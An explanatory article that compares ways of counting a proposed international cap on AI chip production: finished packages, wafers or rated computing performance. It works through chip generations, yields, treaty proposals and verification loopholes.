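# Counting a Cap on AI Chip Production: Chips, Wafers or Computing Performance

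## What a chip production cap is and what could be counted

A chip production cap is a limit on how much AI hardware the world's factories may make in a year. Its proponents want to slow the development of AI, and they start with hardware because the largest AI models need thousands of specialised processors that very few companies can make. These processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, are built for the matrix arithmetic inside AI models and include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. So far the cap exists only in treaty drafts and policy scenarios.

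Suppose a treaty caps production at one million AI chips a year, and designers release a new generation every two years that does twice as much arithmetic per second as the last. In year seven, factories could ship a million chips, just as they did in year one, and still comply with the treaty, but those chips could do eight times as much computing. Real chips don't improve this regularly, but any steady improvement would still raise the amount of computing performance the cap allows.

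A cap on the number of chips would loosen over time as each chip became more powerful. A cap on silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, would also loosen, but more slowly, because designers get part of each generation's gain by putting more silicon into each chip. A cap on computing performance would avoid this problem, but someone would have to score every chip, and companies with money at stake would dispute the scores.

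### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips. That figure comes from the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. According to the same notes, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and probably only two or three plants can run it.

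TSMC starts with blank wafers 300 mm across and prints circuits onto them layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. A regulator could count wafers as they enter or leave production. It could also monitor the machines and supplies used to process them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an international body keep a register of such inputs, including EUV machines, photomasks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and the equipment for advanced packaging and memory.

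The next step is to cut the wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon. AI processors are very large for chips, so only a few dozen fit on a wafer, and some of those have defects. The share that works well enough to sell is called the yield. A regulator could count all the dies or only the good ones. The difference between the two counts grows when a new process has a low yield in its first year.

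Before a data centre can use a die, the manufacturer mounts one or more dies on a base next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. The finished component is called a package. Two or three companies dominate HBM production, and TSMC does much of the packaging with a process called CoWoS. A regulator could therefore count packages or HBM stacks, or measure the capacity of packaging lines.

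Buyers normally use "chip" to mean the package, which can contain more than one processor die. Nvidia's H100 contains one, and its successor, the B200, contains two. If a treaty capped "chips" without saying whether it meant dies or packages, the B200 could count as either one chip or two, and Nvidia would argue for the lower count.

Contract assemblers then fit the packages into servers, often eight to a machine, with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Cloud companies and AI developers install the servers in data centres. A regulator could count the servers, the installed chips or the megawatts of power that a site draws. But a cap at this stage would limit owning or running chips rather than making them, and inspectors would have to cover every large data centre in the world instead of a handful of plants.

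Counting early in production keeps the number of sites small, but it measures AI chip output less directly, because a wafer could become AI processors or smartphone chips. The MIRI notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend monitoring several stages at once: HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and the supply of EUV machines. That would make cheating hard, but the parties would still have to decide which count the legal limit applies to before an inspector could check a wafer count against a package count.

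A cap also needs a definition of an AI chip. MIRI distinguishes current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplying circuits, but warns that designs will change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a threshold in computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. Any of these definitions would misclassify some chips. Nvidia sells desktop graphics cards with a good part of a data-centre chip's speed, and if a cap excludes them, buyers have a reason to use them instead.

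### Speed, work done and the stock of chips

Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of operations on real numbers, which computers store in floating-point form. One such operation is a FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Regulators use the two units for different purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that FLOP measures how much calculation went into training a model, while FLOP/s measures how large a training run a cluster of chips could support. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a typical figure for a cluster. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours.

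Many authors write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because they differ only in the capitalization of the last letter, so "FLOP/s" is a safer way to write the speed in a legal text.

A cap on "delivered FLOP" could mean a cap on the rated performance of the chips that manufacturers ship, or on the number of operations those chips go on to complete. A regulator can calculate the rated performance when the chips ship. For example, a million chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which is close to an H100's theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers, add 10²¹ FLOP/s to the world's capacity. If those chips run for four years at 40 percent of their rated speed, they complete about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If their owners leave half of them switched off, the number of operations completed falls by half, but the rated performance shipped does not change.

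A production cap that counts computing performance has to use rated performance, because the number of operations completed depends on what owners do with the chips for years afterwards. Limiting operations would require meters in data centres. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), for example, proposes a scheme to reduce the computation that companies use to run AI models, mainly to cut emissions and reward efficient methods, but it does not limit how many chips anyone makes.

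For the same reason, a production cap cannot replace a limit on training. In the MIRI report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The million chips in the example, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would do that much arithmetic in about 42 minutes. The cap limits the total computing available for all uses, including large training runs, small experiments and the daily service of customers.

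A cap on annual output is also slow to affect the installed stock, the total capacity of all working chips, which is what AI developers use. The table below continues the example of a million chips a year, with performance doubling every two years. It assumes that each chip works for four years and leaves out chips made before the cap began.

| Year | Chips made that year (millions) | Computing in that year's output | Chips in working order (millions) | Installed stock |
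|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 24 |

*Computing in units of one million first-year chips.*

From year four on, the number of working chips stays at four million, because each year's new chips only replace the ones that wear out. Installed computing still quadruples between year four and year eight, but an inspector who counted chips in data centres would see no growth.

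The distinction between stock and flow also applies to chip factories. MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment than on the sale of chips, because a chip lasts only a few years while a chip factory keeps producing for many. MIRI worries that a country could join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

### Who has proposed a limit, and in what unit

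The fullest proposal for a production quota is a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled "Building the Pause Button". Governments would agree on a ceiling for the world's output of high-performance AI chips, and each producing country or bloc would divide its share among its own manufacturers. The paper lists the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds, and a firm that exceeded its quota could lose the licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. The proposal is modelled on the yearly production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on estimates of legitimate need, and on the way OPEC countries coordinate how much oil they pump.

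The proposal doesn't specify the quota's unit. It describes limiting how many chips can be manufactured, which suggests a count of chips. But it uses performance to determine which chips fall under the quota, and its verification scheme has chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. A quota in chips, wafers or performance would fit the text, but after a few hardware generations the three would permit very different amounts of computing. Governments could revise the quotas in response to risk assessments, demand or hardware stockpiles, which helps. But if a quota loosens automatically as chips improve, keeping the limit on computing the same would require a new political decision each time.

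MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has no production cap. Its numerical limits apply to training. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. New chips are tracked from the factory onwards so that none is diverted to an unmonitored site. Production may continue within that system because, according to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, using the chips to run existing AI should bring large benefits. The fallback in the notes is to ban the production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

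The drafters of a ban don't need to choose a unit, because a limit of zero is the same in wafers as in FLOP/s. They would still need to define an AI chip, since the same factories would presumably keep making other kinds of chips, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to go further and dismantle the supply chain: the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the firms that supply those factories. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand in their chips. This would end production and then reduce the number of chips already in use. A cap on new output can reduce that number no faster than old chips wear out.

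*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario that the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. In announcing it, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* team called it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises the core arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. The plan lets computing grow under supervision, with AI progress coming mostly from more hardware, and limits chip production only when AI-driven growth becomes so fast that governments find it destabilising.

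Two growth figures are associated with that limit, one for the economy and one for hardware production. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the countries use tradable permits for computing hardware and robots to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year, and that this is not one of the plan's core principles. The scenario passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040* caps the production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year. It also gives the United States a 2032 cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance).

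Plan A therefore uses a unit of performance. A treaty would still have to state whether the 5 billion is one year's output or the whole installed stock. The difference is small when production grows fourfold every year, because most of the hardware is new and the stock exceeds the latest year's output by only about a third. Under a flat cap, with chips that last four years, the stock would be four times the annual output.

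Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, gives the scenario's figures for the stock itself. The stock grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (between 26 percent and a doubling) a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that this amounts to about a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the scenario's cap lets the stock keep growing. He fears what so much hardware would do if the deal collapsed, and raises the option of instead banning the construction of new compute and new chip factories, but doesn't discuss how to draft such a ban.

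The plan mostly exempts consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that tradable permits for consumer chips, or a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, would be considered only if production seemed to be heading for about twice its current level. When that happens depends on what is counted, because with steady hardware progress the computing performance produced would double before the number of chips did, possibly many years before.

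In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter who had worked on the scenario suggested a variant closer to an ordinary cap. Research on algorithms would continue, but the supply of compute would be heavily restricted. The commenter guessed that in many cases this alone would provide 15 to 30 more years, but didn't specify a unit for the restriction. The unit matters because a limit on the number of chips that seems heavy in its first year could be light by its tenth.

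### The case against counting at all

Some critics would reject the whole idea of a cap on the grounds that computing is a general industrial capability, closer to electricity than to a warhead. Arms-control treaties count missiles and warheads, which few people want for any other purpose. The same AI chip can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's image analysis or answer schoolchildren's questions, and counting chips doesn't distinguish between these uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede part of the point when they compare chips with satellites. They note that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have a wide range of civilian and commercial uses.

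*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, criticizes compute caps more sharply. It regards them as too coarse because they hold back research on making AI safe along with research on making it more capable. More hardware can even help, because developers who have plenty of it can use safer methods that waste some computing, such as models that reason in readable English rather than in a more efficient form no human can follow. The author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future from ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50 percent from ten years of uniform slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 20 percent from no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show that even a critic of crude caps considers them much better than doing nothing.

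Defenders of counting can answer that chips are the only input to AI suited to a cap. They are physical objects made in a few known plants, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to track. The cap would also have little effect on the rest of the electronics industry if MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It are right that inspectors can easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips made with some of the same processes.

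Governments already count and limit the production of other generally useful goods. OPEC's members negotiate oil production in barrels per day, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets quotas for opioids in grams. Neither system tries to separate good uses from bad at the point of production, because other rules do that. A chip cap would need such rules too, including limits on training, audits of data centres and perhaps exemptions for safety research. General usefulness is therefore a good objection to a cap that stands alone, but a much weaker objection to having a cap at all.

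The comparison with oil and opioids does fail over time, because chips improve. A gram of morphine will have the same effect in ten years as it has today, and a barrel of oil will yield about the same energy, but a package from TSMC will do several times as much arithmetic as one made today. Drafters of a chip quota therefore cannot simply copy the wording of a drug quota.

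## Counting finished chips

A unit cap is a legal limit on the number of AI chips produced each year. Its drafters have to define what counts as one chip, and the industry has no settled definition they could adopt.

### What counts as one chip

Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs twice since the start of 2025. It originally counted the two-die B200, the main chip of its Blackwell generation, as one GPU, and sold a rack of 72 as the NVL72. (NVL is short for NVLink, the connection between the GPUs.) In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Nvidia's annual conference, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From then on, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU. The rack planned for the next generation, Rubin, would still hold 72 packages, as the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out, but Nvidia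 would call it the NVL144.

The new convention also changed the sales figures. Conference slides from Nvidia (2025) compared the four largest US cloud companies' 1.3 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) in 2024 with their 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in 2025, and noted that each Blackwell chip contained two GPUs. The number of GPUs had nearly tripled, while the number of packages had risen 38 percent, from 1.3 million to 1.8 million.

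The convention lasted less than a year. In September 2025 an Nvidia press release (2025) still had 144 in the name of a Rubin rack. In January 2026 Nvidia (2026) launched the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 Rubin GPUs. An editor's note on the Nvidia blog calls the switch from NVL144 to NVL72 a branding change, but the same post mentions a future rack of 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, which is a count of dies. By March 2026 Nvidia was using both of the old numbers for different machines.

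| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages (144 dies) | 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) | 576 Rubin Ultra packages (2,304 dies) |

If a treaty had capped "GPUs" in the ordinary commercial sense, the 2025 change would have halved the number of Rubin packages Nvidia could make, and the 2026 change would have restored the original number.

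A cap could also count units other than dies and packages. Nvidia's current specification describes a "superchip", a circuit board that carries two Rubin GPUs and an ordinary processor. It also lists a single Rubin GPU as 12 chips once the memory is included. One Vera Rubin rack can be counted as 36 boards, 72 packages, 144 processor dies or 1,296 chips.

The board is the worst of these units for a cap, since a manufacturer can put as many packages on a board as will fit. The die is a better unit. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and Nvidia's dies are already about that size. Those in Rubin Ultra each exceed 800 square millimetres, according to The Decoder, so a cap on dies would stop designers from adding much more silicon to each unit. But AMD, Nvidia's main rival, builds its MI325X from eight small compute dies on top of four base dies. A die cap would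 count the MI325X as eight units, or twelve if base dies are included, although it competes with Nvidia's single-die H200. Drafters could correct for this by counting the area of the dies, but that would be close to a cap on wafers.

The remaining option is to count packages, which are what manufacturers test and sell. A workable clause would define a unit as one package containing at least one AI processor die, whatever the manufacturer calls the package. The clause should also require manufacturers to report the number and area of the dies in each model, so that the parties would notice if next year's package contained twice as much silicon as this year's.

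### Which chips to count, and when

MIRI's suggestion of recognising AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would already miss some of Nvidia's products. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a single-die GPU that uses cheaper graphics memory and has three-fifths of Rubin's peak 4-bit performance. Nvidia has also begun selling the Groq 3 LPU, a processor for running finished models quickly, which has no HBM. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of that year's keynote, Huang contrasts the 500 megabytes of memory on one Groq chip with the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, report that Samsung makes the LPU on a production line with spare capacity. Nvidia can therefore make more LPUs without giving up any of its scarce supply from TSMC or the memory makers.

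If the cap does cover LPUs, counting each LPU as one GPU gives odd results. A rack of 256 LPUs (Nvidia, 2026) would use up more than three times as many units as a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, but would have about a quarter of the peak performance with 8-bit numbers.

A speed threshold would cover both products, but it would also cover gaming hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card with a 16-bit peak of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The A100, which filled AI data centres in the early 2020s, has a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴. Drafters who want to cover the A100 but not the RTX 4090 need a criterion besides speed, such as memory or the connections between chips. Chip designers could then try to design around each added criterion.

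The treaty also has to specify when a chip is counted. A manufacturer tests the dies on the wafer, then tests each finished package before shipping it. The final test is the best time to count, because every package that passes is a working chip. Manufacturers often sell packages with a few faulty circuits as a slower model, so these have to count as passing. Inspectors should watch the destruction of packages that fail. If the treaty counted chips at shipment instead, a company could build a stockpile while the cap was in force and ship it once the cap ended.

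If each producing country has its own quota, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, the stage at which chips are counted can also determine which country's quota a chip uses. The processor die in a typical AI chip comes from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea. Counting at the final test assigns the whole package to the country where it is tested. This assignment is arbitrary, but the country is easy to establish.

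### The case for counting units

Once the definitions are in place, a unit cap is easy to audit. Manufacturers already track their products by serial number. An international register could list the serial number of every package that passes its final test, and auditors could compare that list with server assemblers' records and with the chips in data centres. If a serial number was missing from the register or appeared in two places, someone would have broken the rules.

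Memory deliveries offer an independent check. A Rubin package contains eight stacks of HBM, so a company that reported making a million packages but received ten million stacks would have to account for the extra two million, enough for another 250,000 packages.

Counting finished chips doesn't require anyone to measure their performance. Performance depends on the number format and the task, so Nvidia and AMD could argue for years over whose chips are faster and by how much, but they can't seriously dispute how many packages left a factory. Inspectors also wouldn't need to see confidential designs or run test software. This is a large advantage for governments that don't trust each other, and the main reason to accept an otherwise crude unit.

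### How quickly each chip improves

Counting finished chips is simple, but a cap set this way allows more computing performance as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning hardware has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the chips in the ten most powerful AI supercomputers at each point from 2019 to early 2025. Performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, doubling about every 18 months.

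Over five years, growth of 36 percent a year multiplies performance by about 4.7, while growth of 60 percent a year multiplies it by 10.5. The difference between the two rates is probably real, because their confidence intervals don't overlap. Pilz and colleagues put the 90 percent confidence interval for their figure at 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, and the interval for 16-bit hardware in general at 1.28 to 1.48 times.

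They think the difference probably arises because leading supercomputers use the best chips available, whereas the general trend also covers average ones. For that to affect the growth rates, the best chips must also have improved faster than the rest. If they were always three times as fast as the average, both groups would improve at the same rate. The gap could have widened because manufacturers keep releasing modest chips, which are included among the more than 180 accelerators in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia's L4, a small card released in 2023, has the same peak 16-bit performance as the V100, its 2017 flagship. Chips like the L4 hold down the average but are never used in leading supercomputers.

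The two studies also measure slightly different things. Epoch AI notes that tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic, improved performance beyond the 36 percent trend. The A100's peak 16-bit performance is four times as high with its tensor cores as without them. Pilz and colleagues use the highest peak the manufacturer advertises, so their figure includes tensor cores.

The faster rate is the safer assumption for a unit cap. If a company may make only a million chips, it has little reason to make any of them L4s. A cap would probably bring the average chip's performance closer to that of the best chip, and during that shift average performance per chip could grow even faster than 1.6 times a year.

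Something similar has happened without a cap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled because more of the chips were powerful models, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful than three months earlier. That was a one-time change in the product mix, but an inspector who counted only units would have missed it.

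Pilz and colleagues also found that the total performance of the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because the number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6. This suggests that if a unit cap had held the number of chips in those machines fixed, their performance would still have grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

Drafters could compensate by lowering the cap on units each year, but they would have to choose a rate. To hold total performance steady while chips improve by 36 percent a year, the cap must fall by 26 percent a year, which would reduce a limit of one million to about 215,000 after five years. If chips improve by 60 percent a year, the cap must fall by 37.5 percent a year, to about 95,000. If the treaty set the 26 percent reduction but chips improved by 60 percent a year, total performance would more than double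 in those five years.

### Better silicon and more silicon

The table below lists the main recent chip generations. "Dense" performance figures exclude the speedup from skipping certain zeros in the calculation, which can double the advertised figure.

| Chip | Released | Peak dense 16-bit performance (trillion FLOP/s) | Compute dies | Performance per die | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
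| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 310 | 1 | 310 | 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 1 | 990 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 990 | 1 | 990 | 141 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1,300 | 8 | 160 | 256 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 2 | 1,100 | 192 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 288 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 288 |

*Rounded figures. The A100 and H100 are the 80 GB versions.*

Google's TPU v6e (2024) and Huawei's Ascend 920 (2025) each have a 16-bit peak of about 900 trillion FLOP/s, a little below the H100's. But the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, according to Epoch AI's figures.

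From the A100 to Rubin, the performance of Nvidia's flagship chip rose almost thirteenfold in about six and a half years. That is growth by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, close to the rate for leading supercomputers. Part of the gain came from better silicon. The H100 does three times as much arithmetic as the A100 with the same number of dies, and Rubin does 1.8 times as much as the B200, also with no change in the number of dies.

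The gain from the H100 to the B200, by contrast, came mostly from adding a second die. Performance per package rose 2.2 times, but each die was only about 11 percent faster. Both chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, so Nvidia had no new process node to use and added more silicon instead.

Nvidia plans to do the same with Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Its package will have four dies, compared with Rubin's two, and the 2025 slides list it at exactly twice Rubin's 4-bit performance, so the gain comes entirely from the extra dies. The new rack will also hold twice as many packages, so Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, expects it to have at least four times the performance of a Rubin rack.

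A cap on packages would allow both kinds of improvement. A cap on dies would block the gain from Rubin to Rubin Ultra and most of the gain from the H100 to the B200, but none of the gain from the A100 to the H100. The difference also matters for forecasting, because better silicon depends on new process nodes and circuit designs, which take years, while a manufacturer can add dies to a package as soon as its packaging lines can handle them. A cap on packages would give manufacturers another reason to add dies.

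Power use would not reveal the change to an inspector. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the chip accounts for only part of a data centre's power use. According to Nvidia's slides, a 100-megawatt site can hold 45,000 H100s or 42,500 Blackwell packages (85,000 dies). Nvidia's current figure for Rubin is 40,000 packages, assuming the site uses the company's own system for managing power. From H100 to Rubin, the site's power per package rises from about 2.2 kilowatts to 2.5, while 16-bit performance per package rises fourfold.

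### 75,000 chips per buyer

In March 2026, the US government considered a unit cap on chip exports, though not on production. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with each AMD MI325 counting as one chip towards the same limit.

The MI325X has a 16-bit peak about 31 percent higher than the H200's, and about 80 percent more memory. A Chinese company that used its whole allowance of 75,000 chips on H200s would get 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. With MI325Xs it would get 9.8 × 10¹⁹, a difference equal to about 23,500 extra H200s. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer known in March 2025, had a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the same limit would allow the company either a little over a third of Colossus's peak or nearly half of it, depending on the chip.

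Peak figures may overstate AMD's advantage. Many developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, so a buyer might get less of the MI325X's rated speed in practice. The officials may also have thought a 31 percent difference was too small to justify a more complicated rule. That is a reasonable view for two chips of the same generation, since a buyer could get at most about a third more computing than the limit was meant to allow.

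The limit would have worked reasonably well because it applied to particular chip models. If it had covered AI accelerators in general, 75,000 Rubin GPUs would also have complied, with a combined peak of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, four times that of the H200s.

A worldwide production cap could copy the idea and list the models that companies may make, but the regulator would then have to decide how to treat each new chip. Leaving it off the list would ban it. Counting the B300 as one unit would let a manufacturer produce two and a half times as much computing performance with the same quota as it could by making H200s. Counting it as two and a half units would keep the amount of computing the same, but the regulator would then be scoring chips by their performance, which a unit cap was meant to avoid.

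## Counting wafers

A wafer cap limits how many silicon wafers the world's factories may turn into AI processors each year. Manufacturers can't get around the cap by putting more dies in each package, because a package with ten dies uses five times as much of the wafer quota as a package with two.

### Which wafers to count, and when

A chip factory (fab) takes months to process a wafer, so a treaty has to specify whether wafers count when processing starts or when it ends. Epoch AI uses finished wafers in its supply estimates because TSMC reports its revenue from wafers shipped. In a treaty, counting finished wafers would leave the same loophole as counting chips at shipment, because a fab could hold back nearly complete wafers until the treaty lapsed. It would be safer to count each wafer against the quota when processing starts, and to restore that part of the quota if inspectors watch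 the wafer being destroyed.

The number of wafers made in a year is a poor guide to the number of chips finished that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) cites an estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. The leftover dies could become chips later, so a regulator would probably want to count them against the quota when the fab makes them.

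Separating AI wafers from the rest is harder. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 3.8 million wafers made worldwide in 2025 on 3 nm and 5 nm processes. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 10 percent of them for AI chips. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore let AI chip output grow tenfold if phone and PC makers gave up their share. That shift has already begun. Analysts expect AI-related wafers to make up just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

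So the cap has to apply to AI wafers only. A fab knows which design it is printing on each wafer, because every design needs its own set of photomasks. An inspector can also get some indication from the size and number of dies, since a wafer of phone processors carries hundreds of small dies and a wafer of Nvidia's Rubin dies carries about sixty large ones. But AMD builds AI chips from small dies, and some large dies aren't AI accelerators. For example, Nvidia's Vera, an ordinary processor that sits beside the Rubin GPUs, also has a 3 nm die near the maximum size (Chu, Patel and Nishball 2026, *Vera Rubin*).

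A register of designs would be more reliable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to check that they make only authorised designs, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) includes design checks in its hypothetical inspection scheme. However, inspectors would have to see confidential designs.

Whoever counts the wafers couldn't rely on what customers tell the fab about their designs. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that fabs have had great difficulty detecting customers who misstate what a design can do. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei got thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC by ordering through other Chinese firms. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million AI dies in 2023 and 2024, all illicit under US export controls.

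### Dies per wafer and yield

The lithography limit on the size of a die is about 858 square millimetres, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), and Nvidia's dies come close to it. The standard estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, so *d* is 294 mm. For a die of 800 mm², the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1 = 61.8, or 61 whole dies.

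Some of those will have defects. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area:

yield = e^(−AD)

Suppose a wafer has one defect for every ten square centimetres. An 800 mm² die then has 0.8 defects on average, and 45 percent of dies have none, which leaves 27 good dies per wafer. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67 percent and the number of good dies per wafer to 41.

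In practice the yield is higher, because designers include spare circuits. The full H100 die has 144 identical compute blocks, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. Rubin appears to have 124 blocks per die, of which Nvidia uses 112, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). If one block has a defect, Nvidia can switch it off and still sell the die. If we assume, for illustration, that such blocks fill two-thirds of the die, only defects in the remaining third would ruin it, and the yield in the first case would be 77 percent instead of 45. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes.

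At a yield of 70 percent, one wafer provides enough dies for about 21 Rubin packages, so a million packages need about 47,000 wafers. TSMC makes around 150,000 3 nm wafers a month, according to Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (2026). If TSMC passed off just under 3 percent of a year's 3 nm wafers as wafers for phone chips, it could make a million undeclared Rubin packages.

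### How fast performance per wafer grows

The next table applies the formula to Nvidia's four most recent generations. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) gives the die areas for the A100 and H100. Nvidia hasn't published the areas for the B200 and Rubin, so the table uses an assumed area of 800 square millimetres per die, in line with estimates by Smith and HWCooling.

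| Chip | Peak dense 16-bit performance (trillion FLOP/s) | Compute die area (mm²) | Performance per mm² (trillion FLOP/s) | Dies per wafer | Performance per wafer (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 826 | 0.38 | 59 | 18 |
| H100 | 990 | 814 | 1.22 | 60 | 59 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2 × 800 | 1.41 | 61 | 69 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 2 × 800 | 2.50 | 61 | 122 |

*The last column assumes that every die works. Multiply by the yield for a realistic figure.*

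From the A100 to Rubin, performance per wafer increased by a factor of 6.6, or 34 percent a year, compared with 48 percent a year for performance per chip. Performance per chip grew faster because the B200 added a second die to each package. From the H100 to the B200, performance per wafer rose by only 16 percent.

These figures could be a little off. If the Rubin dies were at the lithography limit of 858 square millimetres, performance per square millimetre would be 2.33 trillion FLOP/s instead of 2.50.

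The gap between the two measures could widen. TSMC (2026) plans to offer packages with about ten large compute dies in 2028. A package with ten Rubin dies would do five times as much arithmetic as today's Rubin but would still count as one unit under a cap on packages. Nvidia may not make such large packages soon, since HWCooling mentions reports that it has cancelled its planned four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems.

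Even so, 34 percent a year is fast for a legal limit to loosen. To offset this and hold total performance steady, the wafer quota would have to fall by 25 percent a year, from 100,000 wafers to about 23,000 after five years.

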